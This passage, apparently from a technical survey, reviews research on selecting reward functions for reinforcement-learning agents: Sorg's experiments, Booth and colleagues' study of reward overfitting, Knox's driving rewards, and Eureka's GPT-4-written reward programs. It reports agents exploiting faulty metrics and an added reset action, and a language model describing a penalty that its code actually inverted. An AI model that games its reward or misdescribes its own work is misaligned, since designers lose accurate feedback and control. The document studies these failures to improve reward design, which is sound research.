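Sorg and colleagues tested their claim that a reward can make up for an agent's limits. In most of their experiments, the designer's objective is the number of worms a simulated bird eats, and its average per step serves as F. The designer may give the bird a different, internal reward. They distinguish six kinds of agent, according to which reward the agent pursues and how freely the designer can choose its other settings, such as how far ahead it plans:

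| Reward the agent pursues | Usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective | Conventional agent | Best limited agent with this reward | Best unlimited agent with this reward |
| The best internal reward | Conventional agent with a selected reward | Best limited agent overall | Best agent overall |

If the designer's objective is itself one of the candidate rewards, performance can't fall from left to right or from top to bottom in this table, because each move gives the designer more options and the designer chooses among them by that objective. For the middle column, Sorg and colleagues make the stronger claim that in many environments a selected reward makes the best limited agent strictly better. Finding the best settings for such agents was impractical, so their experiments compare the two agents in the left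 column.

In the first experiment, the bird searches a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird sees the worm, learns from experience how its actions move it, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A plan may need to be eight steps long to reach the worm. With a shorter horizon, the bird's plans often reach no reward, and it moves at random.

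The internal reward is a weighted combination of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it is 0 for an immediate repeat and almost 1 for an action the bird has not taken there for a long time. Sorg and colleagues chose the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. The selected reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at depths of 8 and above, where it can already plan the whole route. At intermediate depths it helped considerably, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

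In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when standing on it. It also treats what it sees at the moment as a complete description of the world, so it keeps no record of which corridors it has just checked. These are the average results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, with the reward per step converted into worms:

| Agent | Objective reward per step | Worms per trial |
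|---|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's objective | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Pursues the selected reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent, which tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent that pursues the designer's objective does far worse than one that moves at random. Its model predicts food where it has found food before, so it gets stuck trying the same place. The selected reward gives novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With this reward, the bird goes round the corridors systematically and eats 65 per cent as many worms as the unbounded agent, although its model still can't predict where the food is. Someone who inferred the designer's objective from those weights would wrongly conclude that it was mainly exploration, with eating a minor part.

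Two further experiments gave the bird a model that fails in one part of its world. In one, the middle of the grid is a dark room covering two squares that the bird can't tell apart. When the bird pursues the objective, it repeatedly enters the room and comes out on the same side, earning 0.0138 per step. The selected reward penalizes visits to places where the bird's predictions have been wrong, so the bird takes the long way round and earns 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 earned by the best agent that avoids the room. In the other experiment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the selected reward raises the result from 0.0335 to 0.0806.

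Rewards selected in either of these worlds also worked well in the other, as did a version with rounded weights. The agent was the same in both worlds and had the same weakness, a model that was wrong in one place.

The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The objective penalizes the agent for every step it takes. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the agent's internal representation except the coarsest. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than improving the resolution did. These results address an objection to comparing only conventional agents, which is that the designer could have achieved the same gain by adjusting other settings.

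### A reward that reverses the designer's preference

The best reward functions described so far all reward what the designer wants and add something else. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) describes a world, Fish-or-Bait, in which the best reward function penalizes what the designer values most. The agent can eat worms in one corner or use them as bait to catch fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn. Fishing requires the agent to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and then go back for another, and the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this.

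Sorg searched for the best reward function for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward function for these lifetimes strongly rewards eating worms and heavily penalizes eating fish, which keeps the agent eating worms. From 26,000 steps, the best reward function rewards eating fish and penalizes eating worms, so that the agent saves them for bait.

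A comparison agent received the designer's own values, plus whatever constant worked best. It didn't benefit from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. The switching point also depends on how often the agent acts at random, since random actions make it harder to carry a worm to the fish. Even if the designer's goals stay the same, the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps would be a poor choice for one of 50,000, because it would still drive the agent away from fish after fishing had become worthwhile.

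### What happens as the limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that selected rewards stop helping once an agent has no limits, which corresponds to the right-hand column of their table. Sorg later derived this from the definitions. The set of unlimited agents includes every possible rule for turning experience into actions, so it includes the rule that does best by the designer's objective, and no internal reward can improve on that rule. The longer paper on Boxes quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only to maximize their number of descendants, but that a person without that understanding benefits from wanting food and sex too.

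The definition doesn't specify how quickly the benefit shrinks. In the planning-depth experiment, the benefit disappeared at a depth of eight, in a world of nine squares. Bratman and colleagues made a stricter comparison, in which agents search for a good reward while they act and the search time counts against a fixed budget for each decision.

In a small foraging world, searching for a reward worked better than spending all the computing time on planning when the budget was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, planning alone worked better. In the board game Othello, with the deepest planning and the largest number of simulated games, the reward search nearly doubled the time per decision, but agents that used it still played better than conventional agents given the same computing time. When agents had to learn the dynamics of a larger foraging world from experience,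 the reward search helped at every budget tested. The search can therefore help agents limited by their knowledge of the world as well as those limited by computing power, and these limits may persist for a long time.

These results support a further inference that none of the experiments tests. As learners get stronger, training on F itself comes closer to matching any other reward, so the best reward needs to depart less from F. The selected policy then approaches the highest score that F allows, including any part of that score that comes from faults in F. For example, a weak learner may be unable to control a humanoid that lurches forward at 2.4 m/s, always near falling, in which case the search returns the steady run at 2.0 m/s. A stronger learner can master the lurch, and the search then selects it because the distance metric already scored it higher than the steady run.

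A stronger learner also helps the designer, because it can learn from sparser rewards and produce policies good enough to pass a stricter test, such as covering 30 metres without overloading any joint. This suggests that the designer should put more effort into F as learners improve.

### The first automated searches

Trying every reward works only when there are few candidates. Even in these small worlds, Singh and colleagues had to restrict each number in the reward to a few values. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), by Niekum, Barto and Spector, instead evolves rewards written as programs. It keeps the programs that score well and alters and recombines them to make new ones, so the search can change the form of a reward as well as its numbers. Eureka later ran a similar loop with a language model writing the programs.

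In Hungry-Thirsty, their search found rewards that beat the natural task-based one. They say such a search should be especially useful when the agent may face many different environments (as in Hungry-Thirsty), when the environment changes during its life (as in the step condition of Boxes), and when its life is short (as in Fish-or-Bait).

Genetic programming still needs a complete lifetime of training to score each candidate. Sorg's alternative adjusts a reward during a single lifetime. An agent that plans turns its reward into behaviour by a known calculation, so it is possible to work out how a small change in the reward would change the agent's choices. Let β be the reward's adjustable numbers, and let Q(a; β) be the return that the agent's plan predicts for action a. The agent chooses a with a probability μ(a) proportional to exp(τQ(a; β)), where τ controls how strongly it favours the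 best-looking action. After each step, the algorithm changes β by

α × r × z,

where α is a small step size, r is the designer's objective reward, and z is a fading sum, over recent steps, of

τ[∇Q(a; β) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b; β)].

The sum inside the brackets is over every action b the agent could have taken, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to β. The bracket gives the direction to change β that makes the chosen action more likely. Changes that favour recent actions are therefore larger when the designer's objective gives high rewards.

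In a version of the worm world, this method tuned 324 numbers at once, far too many for an exhaustive search. Agents with short planning horizons came close to the best possible score within about 5,000 steps. Sorg also gave the agents a map that left out the walls between corridors. Learning then took more than ten times as long, but agents at every planning depth he tested eventually reached the best score.

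They could do so because a table of rewards with an entry for every observation and action can cancel the errors in any map. Sorg proves that for any map and any way of scoring actions, some reward makes a planner with that map reproduce those scores. Such a reward is a policy written as a reward, and its numbers reflect the faults in the map as much as what the designer wants.

One argument for selecting rewards by performance is that the policy never trains on F. The gradient method also weakens this argument, because the designer's objective reward drives every change to β, and β determines the policy. The policy therefore trains on F through the reward. Sorg shows that when the agent plans only one step ahead, the method becomes an existing algorithm for training a policy directly on the objective.

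Dabney and Barto instead traced the reward's effect on fitness back through an agent's whole lifetime. In Hungry-Thirsty, their method took over 100 lifetimes but only minutes of computing, and its reward did nearly as well as the best one from the exhaustive search. The method learns nothing from a lifetime with zero fitness, and it can settle on a reward that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

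In Boxes, Dabney and Barto's reward scored 13,833 in total, slightly more than the 13,374 scored by the best reward from the exhaustive search. A simple handwritten reward scored 11,847. Agents trained on their reward did very well in some layouts and failed to learn in others. Dabney and Barto explain that their metric was total fitness, so faster eating in some layouts could outweigh poor results elsewhere. A designer who wanted an agent that could cope with any layout would have preferred a more consistent reward with a lower total, and would have needed a different metric to select it.

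### A metric that is correct by construction

Across these experiments, the selected reward functions encouraged agents to drink, open empty boxes, revisit neglected squares, and avoid dark rooms or fish. Rewarding each behavior helped a particular learner score well under particular conditions, though the designers valued none of them for their own sake.

The experiments can't show whether selection protects a designer from choosing the wrong metric, because they define success as a high F. Sorg describes a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because nobody ruled that out. He explicitly assumes that designers know their own preferences, and treats finding out what they want as a separate problem. Bratman and colleagues also take the objective as known.

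Hungry-Thirsty also shows how a fault in F could go unnoticed. Suppose the designer wanted an animal free of both hunger and thirst, but wrote a metric that counted only hunger. The search would return the same winner as before. Other rewards on the list kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life. The designer might have preferred one of them, but could not tell this from the fitness scores.

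## Tests with other learning algorithms and a study of expert designers

Singh and colleagues chose their Hungry-Thirsty reward by training Q-learning agents on it, and did not test other kinds of learner in their search. To see how other learners would do, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, trained agents in the same world on thousands of rewards, using different settings and algorithms. They then watched 30 people design rewards for the task by hand.

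### A definition of reward overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it beats an alternative on its training data and loses to it on data in general. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, with learners in place of data. Let A₁ be the learner used in the search, and let 𝒟 be the wider range of learners that people might use with the reward. A reward R₁ is overfit to A₁ if there is another reward R₂ such that

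F(A₁(R₁)) > F(A₁(R₂)), and

average of F(A(R₁)) over 𝒟 < average of F(A(R₂)) over 𝒟.

So R₁ does better with the learner used to test it but worse across learners in general. The original definition allows the environment to vary as well as the algorithm and its settings.

The winner of an outer loop beats every other candidate on A₁, so it meets the first condition. It is therefore overfit if any other candidate has a higher average over 𝒟. With thousands of candidates, most winners will be overfit by this definition, and it matters more how much a winner's performance drops when the learner changes. Overfitting does no harm to a designer who will only use A₁. Both conditions use the same F, so a reward can be overfit even when the fitness metric is perfect.

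### Rankings that change with the learner

Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. Booth and colleagues took each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded combinations that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. F is again the number of steps without hunger, here counted over all of training.

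For each reward and setting, the researchers trained 10 Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. They varied the discount γ and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. This took more than 200,000 training runs. Algorithms based on neural networks need several minutes per run, so the researchers tested them on only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the human study. They compared Q-learning with DDQN, which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a network, and with PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly.

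They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order in both settings minus the share ranked in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
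| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

By chance, 50 per cent of pairs would be in the same order. The figures for algorithms are less certain than those for settings, because with 107 rewards chance can move tau by about 0.13 in either direction. Booth and colleagues kept only rewards whose best policy solves the easier layouts, so all 107 were reasonable attempts. Rankings of similar candidates change more easily than rankings that include obvious failures. Each score averages only ten runs, so luck in training probably lowers every figure in the table.

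Since an outer loop needs only the top of the ranking to be right, Booth and colleagues also trained new agents on the leading rewards, 1,000 for each reward and setting. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the winner in one setting beat a leading reward from another. These are the average scores for three of the rewards, taken from the centres of the published intervals:

| Reward | Place in the search | F at γ = 0.99 | F at γ = 0.5 |
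|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | First at γ = 0.99 | 98,100 | 100,700 |
| −0.05, −0.10, 1.0, 0.5 | Second at γ = 0.99 | 99,100 | 9,900 |
| −1.0, −1.0, 0.0, 1.0 | First at γ = 0.5 | 60,100 | 98,700 |

The first two rewards score almost the same at γ = 0.99, so a search with that discount has no basis for choosing between them. At γ = 0.5, the first does as well as before but the second loses nine-tenths of its score, probably because it slightly penalises drinking. Under the second reward, a hungry agent that quenches its thirst goes from −0.05 to −0.10 per step. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and at γ = 0.99 the meals that follow a drink easily outweigh the penalty. At γ = 0.5, a meal five steps away counts for only 3 per cent of its value, so the agent does better to stay thirsty.

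The top reward at γ = 0.99, by contrast, transferred well to other discounts. It produced both exceptions among the 18 comparisons by beating the local winner at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.8, where it scored 107,300 against 87,700. It had been a candidate in those searches too, so ten runs per reward were not enough to identify the better reward. It transferred less well to the higher learning rate, where it scored 53,800 against the local winner's 76,700.

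Changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the discount. The reward −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 averaged 232,055 over ten runs with DDQN and 107 with A2C, which means the A2C agents hardly ever ate. Booth and colleagues chose this case for its extreme gap, so the gap would be expected to shrink in new runs. In 30 further runs it did shrink but remained large, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

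For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the fitness metric F itself, which is 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise. Selecting a reward therefore did not improve on training with F.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues recruited their 30 participants from four US research universities. They were 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Each received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained with their final choices came in the top ten.

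During training, participants saw a graph of F, a graph of the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. They were in effect running an outer loop by hand, but tried only 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from F alone, yet 97 per cent of participants added some other incentive to the reward.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward. A reward counted as valid in a layout if this policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for F did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the experts had submitted a reward that describes the wrong task in at least some layouts. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid. Eight of the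 12 failed on the larger grid, and 8 of the 18 failed on the smaller one.

### A reward that favours drinking forever

Participant P25 set rewards by judging how good each condition seemed. P25 gave 1 to being fed and free of thirst, which seemed best, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which seemed worst. P25 thought it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry.

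The trouble appears when the rewards add up over time. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent turns back for water whenever it gets thirsty. It has a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before that happens. An average round trip takes about 17 steps:

| Agent's condition | P25's reward per step | Steps per trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
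| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Fed and thirsty | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The trip yields an average reward of about −0.08 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time, and collects 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. If food and water are only three steps apart, the trip yields about 0.32 per step, so the agent should eat.

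A fault like this is easy to miss by trial and error. Each new agent got a random layout and kept it for life, and only a third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners, the hardest case. A participant who trained one agent on a reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of not testing it on such a layout.

Like P25, 83 per cent of participants scored each condition by how desirable it seemed. But an agent may earn more reward by staying in a fairly good condition indefinitely than by repeatedly travelling to reach an excellent one. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned a trade-off like this. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. P23 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

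### Checking a reward without training an agent

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy for each reward. Value iteration starts by giving every state a value of zero. It then replaces each state's value with the highest total available from any action, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. It repeats this step until the values barely change. The best policy is to take the action with the highest total in each state. The calculation doesn't depend on exploration, a learning rate or luck, so a bad result must come from the reward or the chosen discount.

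Outer loops leave this check out partly because value iteration needs the exact rules of the world and a list of its states. Hungry-Thirsty has at most 144 states, whereas a simulated humanoid's state consists of 348 continuous measurements. They also leave it out because the method uses a reward only to produce a policy. If a learner trained on P25's reward happens to settle into eating and never discovers the advantage of staying at the water, the search will score that reward highly and may select it.

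Such a reward can fail later, when someone trains on it longer or with a stronger learner and the agent gets closer to the reward's best policy. This may be common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that designers typically train longer on their final reward than on the ones they tried earlier.

A reward can also pass the check but train an agent poorly. Participant P20 submitted −5, 15, 5, 100, which was valid in the easier layouts but averaged only 1,031 with DDQN. A reward that P20 had tried and dropped, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1, averaged 138,092. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives −0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1, which is close to the dropped reward. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change its best policy, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network whose settings are suited to smaller numbers, so the scale probably caused the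 low score.

### How often the experts overfit

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, Booth and colleagues classed 15, including P20, as having overfit. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on all the rewards each person had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if any of the person's other rewards beat it by at least 20,000 on any of the three algorithms.

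This test is lenient. Training lasted a million steps, so a difference of 20,000 is 2 percentage points in the time spent fed. A typical participant had three other rewards, and each had three chances to beat the final one because the test used three algorithms. Each score was an average of ten runs, but the DDQN average for the reward discussed earlier changed by more than 90,000 when Booth and colleagues repeated the test. The formal definition also requires the final reward to be the better one under the algorithm and settings that the participant used, and the classification doesn't check this.

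In an appendix, they instead compare averages over all three algorithms and find that 11 of 24 participants overfit. The human study makes it plausible that people overfit rewards in practice, but the rate is uncertain. The retraining experiments are better evidence that a reward's success can depend heavily on the learner.

The study's other limits affect its results in different directions. Booth and colleagues point out that they tested only one domain, where they could take the true metric as known. Participants set only four numbers, so they had few ways to tailor a reward to an algorithm, and a longer reward program would offer more. On the other hand, they could have avoided the problem by training on F, which isn't an option when F is too sparse to learn from.

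### How practitioners design rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities, who had all designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 used trial and error. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Many therefore judged rewards at least partly by eye, whereas an automated search would need a formula. When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings.

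Fifteen of the 24 had started from a reward that someone else had written. Overfitting can therefore affect other projects, when a reward tuned for one learner becomes the starting point for another. It can also distort research. If an algorithm's designers tuned the reward on it, a rival algorithm tested on the same reward starts at a disadvantage. Removing a component of the algorithm may lower its score only because the reward was tuned with that component in place. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that can be adjusted to help learning, which amounts to keeping F and R separate.

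Knox and colleagues found the same habits in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and asked their authors how they had designed their rewards. All eight who described the process had used trial and error. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes.

For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and for one that stays parked. Seven gave the crash a higher total. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates how this happens. If each step of progress earns 1 and a crash earns −1, then four steps and a crash earn 3, while staying parked earns 0. The other two rewards gave parking a higher total than a guaranteed crash, but still favoured driving when the risk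 of a crash was high. One gave 1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty for each step, it favoured driving over staying parked as long as more than ten in eleven attempts succeeded.

Trial and error doesn't remove faults like these, because a car trained on such a reward may still drive acceptably in the simulator. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the published policies and suggest that designers would have noticed and fixed any such loopholes. A fault in how the reward ranks crashing against parking can remain if the trained car does neither.

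Selecting reward functions by performance may favour lenient penalties. A heavy penalty for collisions can teach an unskilled driving agent to stop moving, so a designer who judges rewards by early results will tend to reduce it. Knox and colleagues argue that the stated task should keep the proper penalty, while a separate training reward can start with a small penalty and increase it as the driving improves. They accept trial and error for tuning the training reward, and when watching an agent changes the designer's view of the task.

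They also propose eight checks that people can apply to a reward function without relying on a particular learning algorithm, including a comparison of crashing with parking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating driving rewards, but judged some of these checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Later studies

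Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested whether practitioners can recognize a good reward without training on it. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards, drawn mostly from those written by Booth's participants, and asked which suited the task better. To determine the correct answers, they trained agents with three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings, which made a reward less likely to win just because it suited one algorithm. The practitioners chose the better reward 65 per cent of the time unaided, and 93 per cent when they also saw a score, based on Kendall's tau, for how well each reward's ranking of 12 recorded runs matched an expert's. However, the expert's ranking came from F, so any flaw in that metric would also affect the score.

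The same approach helped on a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, again without training any agents as they worked. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the alignment score and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. The group without the score had only five people, and its average and standard error, both 0.20, imply that agents landed nearly every time with one person's reward and almost never with the other four. Both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so designing the reward took a lot of work even with the score.

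Evidence that the best reward depends on the learner extends beyond the gridworld. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, 2024) reports experiments with two algorithms in four environments. The best reward and the best algorithm settings often depended on each other, so Dierkes recommends searching for both together. This should produce a better policy, but it also fits the reward more closely to one learner.

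*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) kept the learner fixed and changed the environment. The candidate rewards combined incentives for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening a door or box. Metoyer tried 120 rewards chosen at random and 120 from an evolutionary search, which mostly tries variations of its best candidates. A reward's fitness was the average success rate during training on two tasks with keys and doors.

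The three best evolved rewards had the highest scores in the search. On new random seeds, their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and all three scored below the three best random rewards. Metoyer suggests that selection on noisy scores explains the fall, though differences between the sets of seeds may have contributed.

Metoyer then compared the best reward from each method. The two did not differ reliably on the training tasks, but on a task that neither search had used, the evolved reward scored 0.46 and the random one 0.30. Training on the task's own reward alone scored 0.004, while an earlier handmade reward that singled out the right key and door scored 0.77. The evolved reward's advantage on the new task matched its higher score in the search, although the random one had scored slightly higher on the fresh seeds.

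Finally, Metoyer gave new agents an action that had not existed during the search. The action reset the quantities used to calculate the reward, which earned the agent nearly all the extra reward available in an episode without any progress on the task. On one of the original training tasks, the evolved reward's score fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents had achieved with the task's own reward and without the added action. The search could not have rejected the reward for this weakness, because no candidate had been tested with that action available.

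## Eureka and its results on robot benchmarks

Before language models could write reward functions, engineers automated the search for a good reward by fixing its terms and tuning their weights, so the search couldn't add a term they had left out. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal, using a reward with six terms such as distance to the goal, collisions and turning speed. An optimizer proposed the weights, and the fitness metric F was how often the trained robot reached its goal. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. After a further search over network sizes, the best agent scored 0.90 in training, against 0.54 for a hand-tuned one, but the gap was smaller in new buildings, at 89 per cent against 86.5 per cent. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*,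 applied the method to simulated walking bodies. With one learning algorithm, a humanoid travelled almost six times as far when they tuned the reward's weights as when they tuned the algorithm's own settings.

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues removed the template and had the language model GPT-4 write each candidate reward as a free-form Python program. Text2Reward, another system from 2023, also used a language model to write reward code.

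### How Eureka searches

Each run of Eureka follows these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that computes the agent's observations. This code shows which variables a reward can use.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each program must return the total reward and the value of each component.
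3. The learning algorithm PPO trains one policy on each program that runs without errors. The program's score is the highest value that F reaches during training.
4. A script summarizes the best program's training in text. For F and for each component of the reward, it lists the values at about ten points in training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and this summary, and writes 16 revisions, which go back to step 3.

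Each run has five rounds of 16 programs, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so a task involves at most 400 candidates. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Writing 16 programs per round makes it likely that at least one will run. If three in four failed to run, all 16 would fail only 1 per cent of the time, and in practice every task had at least one working program in the first round.

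Eureka gives GPT-4 only the best program from the latest round and its summary, so GPT-4 builds on that program even when an earlier round produced a better one. The run still returns the best program from any round.

The text summary helps GPT-4 work out which part of a program helped, which F can't reveal because it is a single number. It also shows what this learner did with each component, which is useful because, as Booth and colleagues found, the same reward can work well with one learner and badly with another. Under the prompt's rules for reading the summary, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, rescale, rewrite or drop any component that barely changes during training, and rescale any component that is much larger than the others. These rules probably speed up the search, but they also fit the reward to one learner, which makes reward overfitting more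 likely.

For example, one humanoid program added exp(speed) to exp(torso height). By the end of training, the speed term had passed 200, while the height term had stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for effort. Speeding up from 4 to 5 m/s now raised the reward by about half a point instead of 94, so the other terms could influence training. The program's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

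### A reward program and its revision

In one task, a simulated robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation, after which a new target appears. F is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row, each to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

The simulator describes an orientation with a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Multiplying the object's four numbers by the target's and adding up the products gives a number d, which equals cos(θ/2) when the object is an angle θ from the target. In the first round, the winning program had a single term:

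R = exp(−20 × (1 − d)/2)

This value is 1 at the target, 0.71 at 30 degrees away and 0.05 at 90 degrees away. The program scored 9.29. According to the text summary, the average reward stayed at about 0.3 for most of training while successes rose steadily from 0 to about 9. The reward probably stayed flat because each success brings a new target that the object doesn't yet match.

GPT-4 judged this term "mostly adequate" and added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. When the object's speed s exceeds 5 radians per second, the revised program subtracts

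exp(−10 × (s − 5)),

and at lower speeds it subtracts nothing. But this expression shrinks as the object spins faster. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and practically zero at 6. It therefore discourages only a narrow range of speeds and leaves very fast spinning unpunished, which is the opposite of what GPT-4 described.

The revised program scored 10.43, so the search selected it. The narrow penalty may have helped, but Ma and colleagues trained only one policy per candidate, so the 12 per cent gain could also be luck. The outer loop compares scores and doesn't check whether a program works as described.

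A second printed program, for turning an object, contains the same inverted penalty, but GPT-4 fixed a different mistake when revising it. The earlier version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep its fingers away. GPT-4 replaced this term with exp(−10 × distance), which rewards closeness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined how reward programs written by language models go wrong and used training diagnostics to flag such faults during revision.

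### What the fitness metrics measured

The benchmarks supply a fitness metric for each of the 29 tasks. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and 20 come from Dexterity, a benchmark for pairs of simulated hands.

| Task | Fitness metric F |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole or a ball | Time before it falls |
| Hover near a point | Minus the distance from the point |
| Follow target velocities on four legs | Minus the error in velocity |
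| Run, as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" | Distance gained from one step to the next |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 metres, otherwise 0 |
| Turn an object with one hand (two tasks) | Number of targets reached in a row |
| Two-handed tasks (20) | 1 for success and 0 for failure, with half credit possible in one task |

GPT-4 couldn't read the code for these metrics, because the only code the script passed on was the observation code. But GPT-4 could infer much of what they measured from the task description, which often states the metric in words, and from the text summary, which lists the values of F. The observation code for the humanoid also computes minus the distance to a target, divided by the length of a time step, and stores the previous value. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the humanoid's speed towards the target, which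 is essentially F.

Some of these metrics leave out part of the task. In one two-handed task, the robot must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F is 1 whenever the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, whether or not any water goes in. By this measure, policies trained with the benchmark designers' own reward succeeded 11 per cent of the time and those trained with GPT-4's revision of it 91 per cent, a large improvement in positioning the kettle. In another task, the hands must push two blocks to separate goals, but F gives half credit when only the left block arrives and none when only the right block does.

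The task descriptions have faults too. For the task *DoorCloseInward*, GPT-4 received a description that required "a closed door to be opened". F can correct a mistake like this because a policy that moves the door the wrong way scores zero, but the search has no way to correct a mistake in F itself. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine rewards but can't define what good performance is.

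The choice of metric can change a policy's behaviour as well as its score. Faust and colleagues tuned the same reward terms with two metrics for a humanoid that had to stand up. When the metric was the height reached, the best policy rose steadily to just above kneeling. When it was the task's standard return, which also counts effort and impacts, the policy stood up fully but then kept falling and getting up again.

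### Results on 29 tasks

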